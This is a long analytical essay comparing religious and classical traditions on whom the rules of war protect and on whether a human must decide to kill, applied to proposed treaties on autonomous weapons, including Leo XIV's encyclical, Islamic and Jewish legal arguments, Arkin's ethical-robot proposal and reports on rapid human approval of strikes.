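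Reading Amalek as a metaphor is safer for Amalek's descendants, but it lets preachers apply the name to anyone. Capelli reports that in 1689 the Puritan minister Cotton Mather told soldiers in New England that their Native American enemies were the Amalek troubling a new Israel. The colonists tried to follow a code of just war when they fought the Dutch, who were fellow Protestants. In October 2023, as Israeli troops entered Gaza, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis to remember what Amalek had done to them. South Africa cited the remark at the International Court of Justice as evidence of genocidal intent, and his office replied that he had meant Hamas.

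### Vitoria and the unbelievers

Several Christian rules, including the ban on crossbows and the custom of not enslaving prisoners, protected only Christians. Reichberg and colleagues trace the Crusades to the belief that the Holy Land belonged to Christians by right, because the birth and death of Jesus had consecrated it.

Vitoria made the best-known case for including outsiders. In *On the American Indians*, another lecture of 1539, he asked whether Spain's conquests could be lawful. Some Spaniards argued that the peoples of the Americas had no rights because they were unbelievers, sinners, or too irrational to own anything. Vitoria replied that they had towns, marriages, magistrates and laws, all of which require reason, and that unbelievers could still own property. He also held that the pope could not give their land away and that their refusal to become Christians did not justify war.

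Vitoria then listed lawful grounds for war, such as stopping human sacrifice or answering force against peaceful Spanish travellers and missionaries. Once the Americans were under a common law, Spain could also accuse them of breaking it. He also allowed harsher conduct against some outsiders. He thought the victors' safety might sometimes require killing every guilty enemy who could bear arms, especially in wars against unbelievers, from whom he expected no just peace. He did not think this would be allowed in a war between Christians.

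### Muslim rebels and foreign enemies

Muslim jurists gave their mildest rules of war to Muslim rebels. As Abou El Fadl explains, rebels qualified if they had a plausible religious argument or grievance, even a mistaken one, and enough followers to be hard to defeat. Jurists required a large following because otherwise any robber could qualify by inventing a cause. Ibn Qudama compared these rebels and the government's supporters to jurists who disagree about a point of law.

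| | Qualified Muslim rebels | Non-Muslim enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Wounded or fleeing fighters | Army must spare them, though many Hanafis disagreed if the rebels had reinforcements | No such protection |
| Captured men | Release when the danger ends | Most jurists let the ruler execute, enslave, ransom or free them |
| Women and children | No deliberate killing, no imprisonment | No deliberate killing, but enslavement allowed |
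| Property | Army must return it | Spoils of war |
| Torture and mutilation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Muslims who fought for plunder or out of tribal loyalty did not qualify for protection under the rules. Jurists treated many of them as bandits. Marsham (2011) quotes the Qur'anic passage that prescribes the penalties for bandits, which include death, crucifixion and the amputation of a hand and a foot.

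*Combatants, not bandits* (Tabassum, 2011) proposes the law of rebellion as a model for modern civil wars. Today a state must treat a captured foreign soldier as a prisoner of war, but it may prosecute a captured rebel simply for fighting. The classical jurists came close to reversing this. They did not hold qualified rebels liable for deaths in battle, and Hanafi jurists generally let the rulings of rebel courts stand after the government retook the territory. But Tabassum accepts that these rules apply only when both sides are Muslim. The caliph Ali, the main authority for them, reportedly called the rebels he fought "our brothers", which explains why the rules were lenient and why they did not extend to outsiders.

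### Rank and caste

In the Mahabharata, a fighter's rank affects how others must treat him. The rules of fair fight mostly concern duels between warriors of similar standing. Bhishma promises to kill ten thousand ordinary soldiers a day, and nobody on his side calls that unfair. Arjuna will not shoot a warrior whose horses have reared, but earlier in the epic he and Krishna help the fire god burn down the Khandava forest and kill the creatures that try to escape. These include Nagas, a race of serpents whom the anthropologist Irawati Karve took to stand for a real forest people.

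Rank could also protect people. Megasthenes, a Greek envoy to India around 300 BCE, reported that farmers kept working close to a battle because soldiers left them alone. By this account, the caste system kept farmers safe as long as they stayed out of the war, though it may have denied them any claim to a fair fight. The forest peoples had neither this protection nor a claim to a fair fight.

### Punishing a wicked ruler

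Chinese writers on punitive war condemned rulers more often than whole peoples. Frettingham and Hwang report that Mozi accepted a punitive war against a state that had fallen into great disorder, attacked others or committed atrocities against its own people. Heaven had to authorise the war through signs such as a midnight sun or a rain of blood. Confucians allowed a true king to remove a tyrant.

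In theory, the tyrant's subjects welcome the invader. When the state of Qi invaded Yan in about 314 BCE, Mencius said, people brought out baskets of food because they expected a rescue. Qi's soldiers then killed their fathers and elder brothers, and Mencius told the king of Qi to release his captives and leave. Mencius also refused to believe an old account of the sage king Wu's punitive war, in which enough blood flowed to float wooden pestles, because he thought the most benevolent of men had been fighting the least benevolent. This argument is weak because it assumes that hardly anyone will fight for a bad ruler. Some people do, and Xunzi's true king shows them no leniency.

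Daoists distrusted the idea of righteous war. Frettingham and Hwang cite Ellen Zhang's reading of the *Daodejing*, according to which talk of righteous war often just serves whoever uses it. This is a good objection to any ruler who is free to decide for himself that his neighbour is wicked.

### When the enemy breaks the rules

Even people a rule covers can lose its protection. Under reciprocity, a rule binds one side only while the other side keeps it. The argument is partly about fairness, since an army that keeps a rule its enemy breaks accepts the rule's limits without getting its protection. It is also about incentives, because an enemy who expects no retaliation has less reason to stop breaking the rule. Qur'an 2:194 permits Muslims to attack an aggressor in the way that he attacked them.

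Islamic sources also limit retaliation against enemies who commit atrocities. After the enemy mutilated the Prophet's uncle Hamza at the battle of Uhud in 625, some Muslims wanted to do worse in return. Commentators connect this with Qur'an 16:126, which limits retaliation to the equivalent and adds that patience is better. Abou El Fadl reports that if Muslim rebels executed their hostages, the government was not allowed to kill the hostages it held in response.

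That ruling might only reflect kinship between Muslims, but a story about Mu'awiya, a seventh-century caliph, concerns outsiders. When the Byzantines broke a treaty with him, he is supposed to have released the hostages they had given, saying that it was better to answer treachery with good faith than with treachery. *Narrated Amr ibn Abasah* shows him less favourably. In it, he marches towards Byzantine territory during a truce so that he can attack when it expires, but turns back after one of the Prophet's companions objects.

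The hostages had not broken the treaty, and killing them would have punished them for what their government did. Reciprocity makes more sense for rules that protect soldiers from one another's weapons than for rules that protect bystanders, who usually cannot make their own side comply.

### Emergencies

In Islamic law, *darura* (necessity) lets a starving man eat carrion and other meat that the Qur'an forbids. Jurists drew from this the maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, which a commander facing defeat could apply to almost anything. But other maxims limit necessity to what the danger requires, and jurists generally held that nobody may save his own life by killing an innocent person, so the starving man may not kill his neighbour for food. Al-Ghazali's exception for the whole community's survival is narrow for the same reason.

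Hindu texts have a law of distress, *apad-dharma*. In the Mahabharata, the sage Vishvamitra steals a dog's haunch during a famine and argues that a man has to stay alive to do his duty. The same part of the epic lets a king in danger deceive his enemies and take more of his subjects' wealth than usual. Bhishma teaches this law, but he also gives the best reply to it earlier in the same book, when he says it is better to die keeping to dharma than to win by a sinful act. Manu adds that anyone who relies on the law of distress when not in distress gets no reward in the next world.

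Michael Walzer gave a modern version of the argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", which requires a danger that is both imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain met these conditions after the fall of France in 1940, when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had few ways of striking back except by bombing German cities. He judged that the emergency had passed by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

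The American Jesuit John Ford had already answered this argument from the Catholic side in 1944, while the raids were still under way. He argued that most people in an industrial city were noncombatants, that a bombing campaign meant to break their morale must intend to harm them, and that no military gain could justify this. Ford's rule could require a country to accept conquest, which few governments would do. But Walzer's own example supports Ford on one point, because the bombing continued after the emergency ended.

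### Writers who rejected restraint

Some writers rejected much of the code even for ordinary times. Kautilya argued that a king with the stronger army can fight openly, at a time and place he has announced, but a weaker king should wage covert war, using night attacks, assassins and bribed officers, because his duty is to preserve his kingdom.

The seventh-century writer Bana called Kautilya's teaching merciless and asked what could be righteous for people who followed it. But Kautilya did require troops storming a fort to spare anyone who had fallen, turned away, surrendered or dropped his weapons. Although he rejected fair fighting, he kept this rule, perhaps because defenders who expect to live give up sooner.

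The Chinese Legalists, who wanted a state organised for farming and war, went further. The *Book of Lord Shang* advises a ruler that he will profit by doing what his enemy would be ashamed to do, and the state of Qin rewarded its soldiers with ranks for the heads they took. Han Fei, a later Legalist, told of a king who won the allegiance of 36 states by practising benevolence and was then destroyed by a frightened neighbour. Han Fei concluded that benevolence had worked in antiquity but no longer did.

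Xunzi heard a similar argument from his pupil Li Si, who pointed out that Qin had been winning for four generations without benevolence. Xunzi answered that Qin lived in constant fear that the other states would unite and crush it. They failed, and Li Si became Qin's chancellor. But Qin's empire collapsed in 207 BCE, fourteen years after it had unified China, and the Han scholar Jia Yi blamed its lack of benevolence. This reply would not work for a cruel state that lasted. The Legalist advice to do what an enemy would be ashamed to do is better evidence for the norm, because it gives an advantage only if enemies do feel shame.

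### What remains of the shared norms

The argument from convergence began with the premise that the traditions share norms about how people may fight. If each tradition had told soldiers to spare only the children of their own people, the rules would share the same wording, but none would require soldiers to spare a foreign child.

One reply is that every tradition also offers grounds for protecting everyone. In Genesis, all human beings are made in the image of God. Kimelman quotes Philo, a Jewish philosopher in first-century Alexandria, who thought that even a man who kills justly has something to answer for, because all people are kin. Vitoria defended the property of unbelievers. Al-Sarakhsi held that disbelief is a matter between a person and God, and that Muslims kill unbelievers in war only to avert the danger they pose. Mozi wanted people to care for other countries as they care for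 their own.

The objection is that choosing these passages already assumes the modern norm. Deuteronomy 20 belongs to the Torah as much as Genesis does. A reader who gives Genesis priority over Deuteronomy needs a reason, and if the reason is that decent people now believe in universal protection, the tradition adds nothing to that belief. Kelsay, in *Just War Jihad and the Study of Comparative Ethics*, writes that some differences with the past show us what we have "learned to avoid". He is probably right, but anyone who calls the change learning has already judged the old practice by a newer standard.

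This objection is weaker where the choice came long before the modern norm. Rabbi Joshua, around 100 CE, and al-Sarakhsi, in the eleventh century, were not trying to agree with the Geneva Conventions. Abou El Fadl reports that al-Sarakhsi's view of why unbelievers may be killed prevailed after the tenth century through argument among Muslim jurists. These changes may have had other causes, as Capelli's account of the rabbis suggests, but people within each tradition made them for their own reasons.

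The classical texts fall well short of giving enemies equal protection. Al-Sarakhsi accepted the enslavement of captives, and Maimonides offered the Canaanites peace only as subordinates. Many premodern writers would have agreed that being an outsider is not enough reason to kill someone, though Maimonides' rule for a town that refused peace violates even that principle. The idea that an enemy's child deserves the same protection as one's own is mostly modern, so the classical texts cannot be the main authority for a treaty that depends on it.

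### Exceptions in a rule on autonomous weapons

Rules on war can still leave people out, though no government today would propose a treaty that protected only its co-religionists. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapons, at first applied mainly to wars between states, and its members did not agree to extend it to civil wars until 2001. A limit on autonomous weapons that did not cover civil wars would leave rebels and nearby villagers unprotected. Software could also exclude people. An army could load strict targeting settings for a war with a neighbour and looser ones for a distant insurgency, much as Muslim jurists set different conditions for using mangonels against rebels and against unbelievers. Inspectors could compare the two sets of settings if they were allowed to see them.

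A reciprocity exception can work when breaches are easy to see. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. This made the Protocol in effect a ban on first use, and the armies in Europe largely kept to it on the battlefield in the Second World War. Soldiers usually know when someone has gassed them, but they may be unable to tell from a wrecked drone whether the enemy broke a rule, so each side could falsely claim that the other broke it first.

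The most sympathetic case for a necessity exception is a small country resisting invasion. If the invader jams its radio links, its remotely piloted drones stop working, and weapons that choose their own targets may be its best defence. If the alternative is conquest by a murderous regime, the country is in much the same position as Walzer's Britain. But jamming is routine in modern war, so an exception for lost radio links would apply on most days of the fighting. An exception for national survival would be narrower, but the government claiming it would also decide whether it applied.

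Any such exception would also require preparation, because a government that wants to remove human approval in an emergency must first buy weapons that can work without it, test them and train crews to use them. Every army could then own autonomous weapons ready for use, and its own government alone would decide whether an emergency justified switching them on.

A state may still come to need a banned weapon even if the treaty has no exception for emergencies. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has none, and in 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. But withdrawal takes six months, and a country at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. A government that thinks it will need the weapon therefore has to say so publicly before the fighting starts, while its voters and neighbours still have time to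 object.

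## Whether a human being must decide to kill

A government that removes human approval in an emergency does wrong only if killing required human approval in the first place. No classical author says that it does. Anyone who attributes the requirement to a tradition is drawing an inference, usually something like this:

1. Someone may kill in war only if he has the authority to do it, intends it rightly and can answer for it afterwards.
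2. A machine has no authority and no intentions, and it cannot answer for anything.
3. So a machine may not decide to kill.

But a spear also has no authority, intentions or answerability, and nobody concludes that soldiers may not use spears. The conditions apply to the person holding the spear. Whether they rule out a weapon that selects its own target depends on whether that weapon is still a tool, like the spear, or has taken over the decision the conditions were meant to govern.

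### What the traditions ask of the person who kills

Aquinas required three things of a just war: a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. *Just Peace or Just War?* describes authority and intention as limits alongside just cause, so a just cause alone was never enough. For Augustine, the real evils of war were cruelty, love of violence and lust for power, more than the deaths of people who would eventually die anyway. A machine feels no hatred, so it largely avoids these evils, but it also doesn't aim at peace, which a right intention requires.

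Augustine also gives the other side some support when he writes that a man who kills on lawful orders is like a sword in its user's hand, so responsibility for the killing belongs to whoever gave the order. Aquinas quotes this with approval. If the comparison fits a soldier, it surely fits a drone. But Aquinas also held that an executioner must not carry out a plainly unjust sentence, so the person he compares to a sword can refuse an order and sometimes has a duty to.

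The Bhagavad Gita, the part of the Mahabharata in which Krishna persuades Arjuna to fight, has a similar tension. Krishna tells Arjuna to be merely an instrument, because Krishna has already destroyed the enemy. Yet near the end he tells Arjuna to think it all over and then do as he wishes. Because Arjuna must still deliberate, his role as an instrument is a poor precedent for a drone.

Buddhist ethics gives intention more weight than the other traditions do. Theravada commentaries count an act as killing only if the killer knows the victim is alive, means to kill him and brings about his death. A machine cannot kill by that definition. But the commentaries also list the ways a person can kill. These include giving an order and setting a fixed device such as a pitfall, so a person who set a trap has killed even if he was asleep when it worked.

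Confucians would start from *ren*, or humaneness. Mencius told King Xuan of Qi that he could become a true king because he had once spared an ox he saw trembling on its way to slaughter. The king had ordered a sheep killed instead because, Mencius explained, he had seen the ox but not the sheep. If compassion depends largely on seeing the victim, a commander who never sees whom his weapon attacks has little occasion to feel it. Mencius told another king that a ruler who blames the harvest when his people starve is like a man who stabs someone to death and then blames the weapon. By the same reasoning, a commander could not blame an autonomous weapon for the people it kills.

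These texts strongly support the idea that some person must answer for a killing, but give much less support to the idea that a person must choose each victim.

### Pope Leo XIV's three requirements

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* is the most authoritative modern religious statement on the subject. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) places encyclicals near the top of Catholic teaching, below only documents such as those of the Second Vatican Council. Leo built on Pope Francis's 2024 statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

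Leo sets three requirements for military AI in paragraph 200. People must be able to trace each use of force to human decisions, so that nobody can blame the machine. Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The world must develop a shared framework to curb the AI arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes more of the wording, in which Leo calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it, and rules out delegating lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes".

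Leo's wording goes further than a rule on autonomous weapons alone, because it covers two separate faults, "opaque" and "automated". A sentry gun that fires at anything moving is automated but not opaque, since its owner knows how it works. A decision-support system is opaque if it ranks targets by a method no officer understands, even when an officer makes the final decision.

Leo also objects that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, reproduces paragraph 197, where he cites the Holy See's view that such weapons make war more "feasible" and so violate the principle of last resort. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian. In paragraph 198 he adds that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

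Yet Leo calls just war theory "outdated" in paragraph 192, which is odd because last resort is one of its criteria. Cusimano Love thinks the media outlets that reported the end of the tradition misread him. In her view, he means that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are more effective tools, and that politicians have misused the theory to justify almost any war. She advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so she may be inclined to play down a break with the past. But paragraph 197 refers to legitimate self-defence, which supports her reading. A Catholic who wants to limit autonomous weapons can still cite Aquinas, but would do better to rely on Leo's requirements about responsibility, which don't depend on just war theory.

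### Legal capacity and worship in Islamic law

Muhammad and Rahmani (2026), two scholars in Pakistan, work out the argument in detail for Islamic law in *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*. They start from *ahliyya*, or legal capacity. People have it if they have reason, will and intention and can bear responsibility for what they do. Retaliation, blood money, sin and reward all presuppose this capacity. A machine lacks it, so they conclude that its killings have no accountable agent, and that Islamic law forbids military action without one.

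Muhammad and Rahmani also argue that jihad is an act of worship, valid only if the person performing it is a sane adult Muslim who intends to draw nearer to God. A machine can't meet any of these conditions, so nothing it does in battle is jihad. They conclude that using autonomous weapons to attack is unlawful.

Both arguments seem to rule out too much. A mangonel has no legal capacity and cannot worship, but the jurists let armies use it. And if everyone who fights must be Muslim, Pakistan's Christian soldiers could not lawfully fight either. Islamic law can also attribute a death to someone who was not there. In the Hanafi school, if a man digs a pit in a public road and a passer-by falls in and dies, the digger's kin owe compensation. Muhammad and Rahmani themselves quote a hadith in which God admits three people to Paradise for a single arrow: its maker, its supplier and the man who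 shot it. They cite it to show the merit of making weapons, but it also suggests that responsibility can extend to those who make them, much as Leo wants it to.

They could reply that a mangonel's crew choose where and when to shoot, while an autonomous weapon makes a further choice that nobody with legal capacity has made. This argument is better than the one about worship because it is based on what is new about the weapon.

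They also allow autonomous weapons that only protect civilians, soldiers or installations. They draw this exception from their discussion of international humanitarian law and offer no Islamic source for it. It doesn't fit the law well either, because Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". If killing requires legal capacity, a sentry gun that shoots an intruder lacks that capacity as much as a drone that hunts him does. The exception works best for weapons that destroy rockets and drones, because destroying those doesn't require killing anyone.

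Making autonomous weapons is a separate question from using them. Qur'an 8:60 tells Muslims to prepare whatever force they can against their enemies, and Muhammad and Rahmani report that some scholars treat making the weapons of the day as a collective duty. Al-Qaradawi thought Muslims must build nuclear weapons but must not use them. A Muslim government that agreed with him could sign a ban on using autonomous weapons more easily than a ban on producing them. Muhammad and Rahmani themselves want states not to build them. Rahmani advises the ICRC, so theirs is another scholarly work with ties to an organisation that wants new limits.

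### A courtyard that steals a goat

Jewish law has long discussed people who act through something that cannot be blamed. The Talmud holds that there is no agency for wrongdoing: if a man sends a competent adult to steal, the thief is liable, though the sender is also morally at fault. The sage Ravina limited this rule to agents who are bound by the law. A courtyard can acquire property for its owner, but if it acquires someone else's goat, the courtyard's owner is liable, because a courtyard is not bound by the law. His colleague Rav Sama gave a slightly different reason, that a courtyard cannot refuse.

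In *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah*, a legal opinion for Conservative Judaism, Nevins (2019) applies both reasons to machines. On this reasoning, the person who sent the machine is liable because the machine is not bound by the commandments and cannot refuse, so its lack of capacity leaves no gap in responsibility.

The Jewish law of damages is less reassuring. A man who sets a dog on his enemy does wrong, but some authorities don't treat the bite as his own act, because the dog directs itself. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, used cases like this to argue that passengers in self-driving cars are not liable for accidents they could not have expected. Nevins quotes another rabbi, Aharon Lichtenstein, who worried that a clever thief could escape all liability by acting through enough intermediate steps. A commander who releases a swarm of drones also acts through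 many intermediate steps.

Nevins concludes that autonomous weapons must not use lethal force against people without human direction. He treats systems differently if they attack missiles or sensors. Elsewhere he says that machines should consult people in any life-or-death case unless the delay would endanger life. His ruling on weapons does not repeat this exception. If it did, the exception would remove most of the rule, because delay in a firefight nearly always endangers somebody.

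Other Jewish writers weigh these concerns differently. Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* calls broad use of such weapons "a terrible moral mistake". It says that lawyers can solve the problem of legal responsibility, but that the people behind an autonomous strike would still not reckon with it morally. *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025) accepts that a machine unable to recognise a person's worth treats him as an object when it kills him, but gives precedence to preserving life and social harmony. That article concerns police work, where a gunman may be seconds from killing a hostage, so its conclusion may not apply to war.

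### Remorse and dignity

Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), an SGI paper, draws on the movement's late president, Daisaku Ikeda. In 2019 he asked whether, with these weapons, anyone would still pause on recognising the enemy as a fellow human being, and whether anyone would feel remorse afterwards and resolve to make peace.

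SGI illustrates the point with a parable from the early Buddhist scriptures. In an age of weapons, people hunt one another like deer, but a few refuse to take part. When the killing ends, those few greet strangers with joy, and compassion gradually returns to society. The parable suggests that wars end partly because individuals become unwilling to kill, which a machine never does. It does not address who must approve an attack.

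The appeal to remorse is strongest where soldiers feel it. Ikeda had in mind Richard von Weizsäcker, a former German president who remembered the enemy soldiers of the Second World War as men worried about their own survival, much like himself. Many soldiers have killed without thinking of the enemy this way.

SGI and Leo both object that AI reduces its victims to data. This is a common way of saying that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but it is hard to turn into a rule. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. If the objection is to reducing people to numbers, it also applies to most artillery, because a gunner who shells a grid reference does the same.

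Religious groups have also made joint statements. SGI's *Stopping Killer Robots* lists two, from 2021 and 2023, and Human Rights Watch reports that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined the second. Members of a campaign against these weapons organised both, so the statements show that believers of several faiths can support limits, but not how many do. Leo's encyclical is official teaching for 1.4 billion Catholics, while Muhammad and Rahmani's article binds nobody, and Nevins wrote for one branch of Judaism. All four meet, to some degree, the earlier standard that people with standing in a tradition can derive a norm from sources other members accept, but only the encyclical comes from someone who can speak for a whole church.

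### Whether a commander can supply what the machine lacks

A commander with proper authority might release a drone, intend it to attack only enemy soldiers, and accept responsibility for whatever it does. He would then seem to meet all three conditions in the first premise. This is the most serious objection to the argument for human control, and the old texts give it a good deal of support. Buddhist commentators blamed the man who set a trap, the English synod gave penance to archers, and Muslim jurists allowed mangonels, though trappers, archers and mangonel crews could not be sure whom they would hit.

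The commander intends to kill "enemy soldiers", while the drone kills a particular man. Anyone who objects that the commander's intention is too general must also condemn the mangonel, because its crew's intention was no more specific.

A better answer is that an autonomous weapon can act on a decision after the circumstances have changed. The crew of a mangonel choose a wall and a moment, and the stone lands a few seconds later, while what they knew about the fortress is still true. But suppose a commander sends a drone at dawn to destroy trucks carrying rockets along a valley road. By noon the soldiers have left, and villagers are using the same trucks to escape. The commander never intended to kill the villagers and would have called off the attack if he had known, but his authority and good intention at dawn do not protect them.

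Traps have the same fault, which is one reason most states have banned anti-personnel mines. A mine can kill a child twenty years after the war has ended.

The old precedents therefore support a rule that a person must choose the place and time of an attack narrowly enough for his judgment still to hold when someone dies. This is weaker than a rule that he must choose each victim. Ordering machine-gun fire into a line of trees meets the weaker rule, and sending a drone to search those trees for five minutes may also meet it, but sending the drone to search a province for a month does not.

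A group, rather than one person, might be answerable for a killing. A state could accept liability for every death its weapons cause, much as a Somali clan shares the compensation of a hundred camels when a member kills someone. That would help the victim's family, but it would give the individual commander less reason to be careful, and the state, unlike the clan, might not know which person was responsible.

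### Ronald Arkin's case for robots

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument against requiring a human decision to kill. He asked for a machine that behaves better than the average soldier, not a morally perfect one, and he thought this was a modest standard. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

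*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, by a supporter of Arkin, explains why a robot might do better. A robot feels no fear, fatigue or anger over a friend's death. Like any unmanned weapon, it can also take the risk of waiting when it is unsure. Arkin's design blocks the weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies every relevant rule in its software, including the law of war and the rules of engagement for that mission. If the robot cannot identify the target, it holds fire. Arkin also proposed a variable for guilt, which would rise when an attack did more harm than predicted and would progressively disable the robot's weapons. Even without anyone feeling remorse, this might produce some of the caution that SGI hopes remorse will bring.

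The supporter's main example is the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that an American gunship destroyed in October 2015. The supporter argues that a robot of Arkin's design would have had the hospital's coordinates in its rules and would not have fired. But the American investigation found that the gunship's crew had taken off without loading the list of protected sites. A robot launched in the same hurry would not have had the list either. If its designers had planned for a missing list, the robot might have held its fire entirely, which would count in Arkin's favour.

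Critics have long objected that software cannot tell fighters from civilians. Whether it can depends on the technology and the task, since recognising a tank is much easier than judging who is a threat at a checkpoint. An argument for human control that relies on machines being worse than soldiers weakens as machines improve. Critics also object that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Arkin's supporter accepts this and proposes training machines by example, somewhat as parents train children. Arkin dislikes the idea because such a machine could not explain its choices. His supporter answers that people often invent their explanations afterwards. Even if they do, a court can cross-examine a soldier and punish him for lying.

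The design also lets whoever buys the weapon choose its settings. Arkin's robot holds fire in doubtful cases, but as his supporter admits, another army could build one that fires in those cases. Leo makes the related point in paragraph 107 of the encyclical that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality.

None of these objections answers the strongest version of Arkin's argument. Suppose soldiers at a country's checkpoints wrongly kill 30 people a year and machines would kill 10. A rule that keeps the soldiers there would result in 20 more wrongful deaths a year. The victims would be drivers and passengers, who probably care very little whether the shooter has legal capacity. Someone who still insists on a human decision must think either that having a human decide justifies those deaths or that the figures leave something out.

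Accuracy might not be enough to justify letting a machine kill. Aquinas held that only public authority may put even a criminal to death. He would therefore forbid a vigilante to kill, even one who had never killed the wrong man. But an army's robot acts for a public authority, so this objection applies only if the robot is more than a tool.

The figures may leave out the chance of mercy beyond duty. As the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI points out, much of the law of war permits force without requiring it, which leaves soldiers free to show mercy. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. The law of war would have let him, though Manu's rule against striking the naked might have forbidden it. Once machines do all the killing, the Institute argues, neither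 side can reasonably hope for a choice like Orwell's. This is a real loss, but only a great many such choices would outweigh 20 deaths a year.

Soldiers may also lose the ability to make these choices. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through repeated practice, so an army that hands its decisions to machines will gradually lose those virtues. In 2013 American regulators warned airlines that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover a plane by hand. An officer with little practice in deciding whom to spare would likewise be less able to step in when the machine made a mistake.

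Installing Arkin's blocking software on weapons that people operate would keep most of the benefit he describes without letting a machine decide to kill. The software could stop an attack but never start one. If a frightened soldier at a checkpoint pulled the trigger, the software could block the shot. This would prevent many of the wrongful killings that Arkin worried about, though it would sometimes stop a soldier from defending himself. It would not help when a person cannot act at all, such as when the radio link fails or a missile is two seconds away.

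### Approval in twenty seconds

Keeping a person in charge of the decision achieves little if he approves everything. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the army had used software called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officer's account is right, a human being with legal capacity and proper authority approved every strike, but that approval made very little difference.

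A reviewer like this meets Muhammad and Rahmani's conditions at least formally, since he is a sane adult who could have refused. He would not meet Leo's, because 20 seconds is hardly enough time for "self-aware and responsible" control. Mencius's king spared the ox because he saw it, and would not have done so if he had seen only its number on a list.

An army could test whether its reviewers are exercising judgment by disconnecting the weapons and slipping in strike proposals it knows to be wrong. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice. If a reviewer approved 15 of 20 proposed strikes on people the army knew were civilians, nobody could seriously claim that he controlled the system. A treaty that required human approval without such a test would be easy to satisfy and would protect few people.

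### Four rules that could follow

People who accept the argument from intention and answerability can still draw different rules from it. The table shows how four of these rules apply to four weapons.

| Rule | Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Sentry gun that shoots intruders at a base | Drone that hunts soldiers on its own | Strike that an officer approves in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
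| No autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Informed human judgment before each attack on a person | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No offensive use of autonomous weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The interfaith statement of 2021 came close to calling for a total ban by rejecting the development of fully autonomous weapons. A total ban would forbid a gun that saves a ship's crew from a missile and kills nobody, which the argument does not justify. Although it seems the strictest option, it would also allow the 20-second approval, because a person formally decides.

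SGI supports the second rule, and Nevins comes close to it. This rule fits the argument much better, since destroying a missile takes no life that anyone must answer for, but it leaves out decision-support systems. Leo's requirements are nearest to the third rule, which covers those systems. Inspectors would find that rule the hardest to check, because an officer's judgment leaves less evidence than a weapon's design does. The precedents of the mangonel and the trap might justify a looser version, in which a person judges a small area and a short time instead of each target.

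Muhammad and Rahmani's ban on offensive use is probably the easiest for armed forces to accept. It also has a precedent in folklore. *Defensive Autonomous Weapon Systems, Humanitarian Intervention, and the Golem of Prague* treats the golem, an artificial man who protects the city's Jews in legend, as an early autonomous weapon for defence only. Nevins notes, however, that no explicit source credits the famous rabbi of Prague with a golem before 1847, more than two centuries after his death, which weakens the legend as evidence. The ban would be hard to apply in practice because an army can defend ground it has just seized. An invader could put sentry guns around each new base as he advanced and call them all defensive.

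## What fighters and the public accept today

Supporters of any of these rules can claim that fighters today show more restraint when a rule comes from their own tradition, and that people in very different cultures object to machines that decide to kill. Researchers have partly tested both claims.

### Soldiers, guerrillas and jihadists

The Red Cross has changed its position on the first claim. In 2004 its researchers advised it to teach the law of war as law and leave morality out, because moral values seemed too relative to rely on. In 2018 Terry and McQuinn came close to the opposite view in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, concluding that the law influences fighters more when trainers link it to local norms and to the values behind it. Their evidence came from a two-year project on eight armed forces and groups: the Australian and Philippine armies, two guerrilla movements in Colombia,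 two jihadist groups in Mali, and Dinka and Nuer cattle-keepers in South Sudan, who return home after fighting for their communities.

The project's best causal evidence comes from experiments that the political scientist Andrew Bell ran with soldiers. He asked Australian soldiers to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some got no further information. Others read that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded to this information more than other ranks did, and they responded most when they read both objections. In another experiment, run in both armies, Bell varied how many comrades objected. Soldiers became more reluctant as the number grew, but the effect tapered off once half the unit objected.

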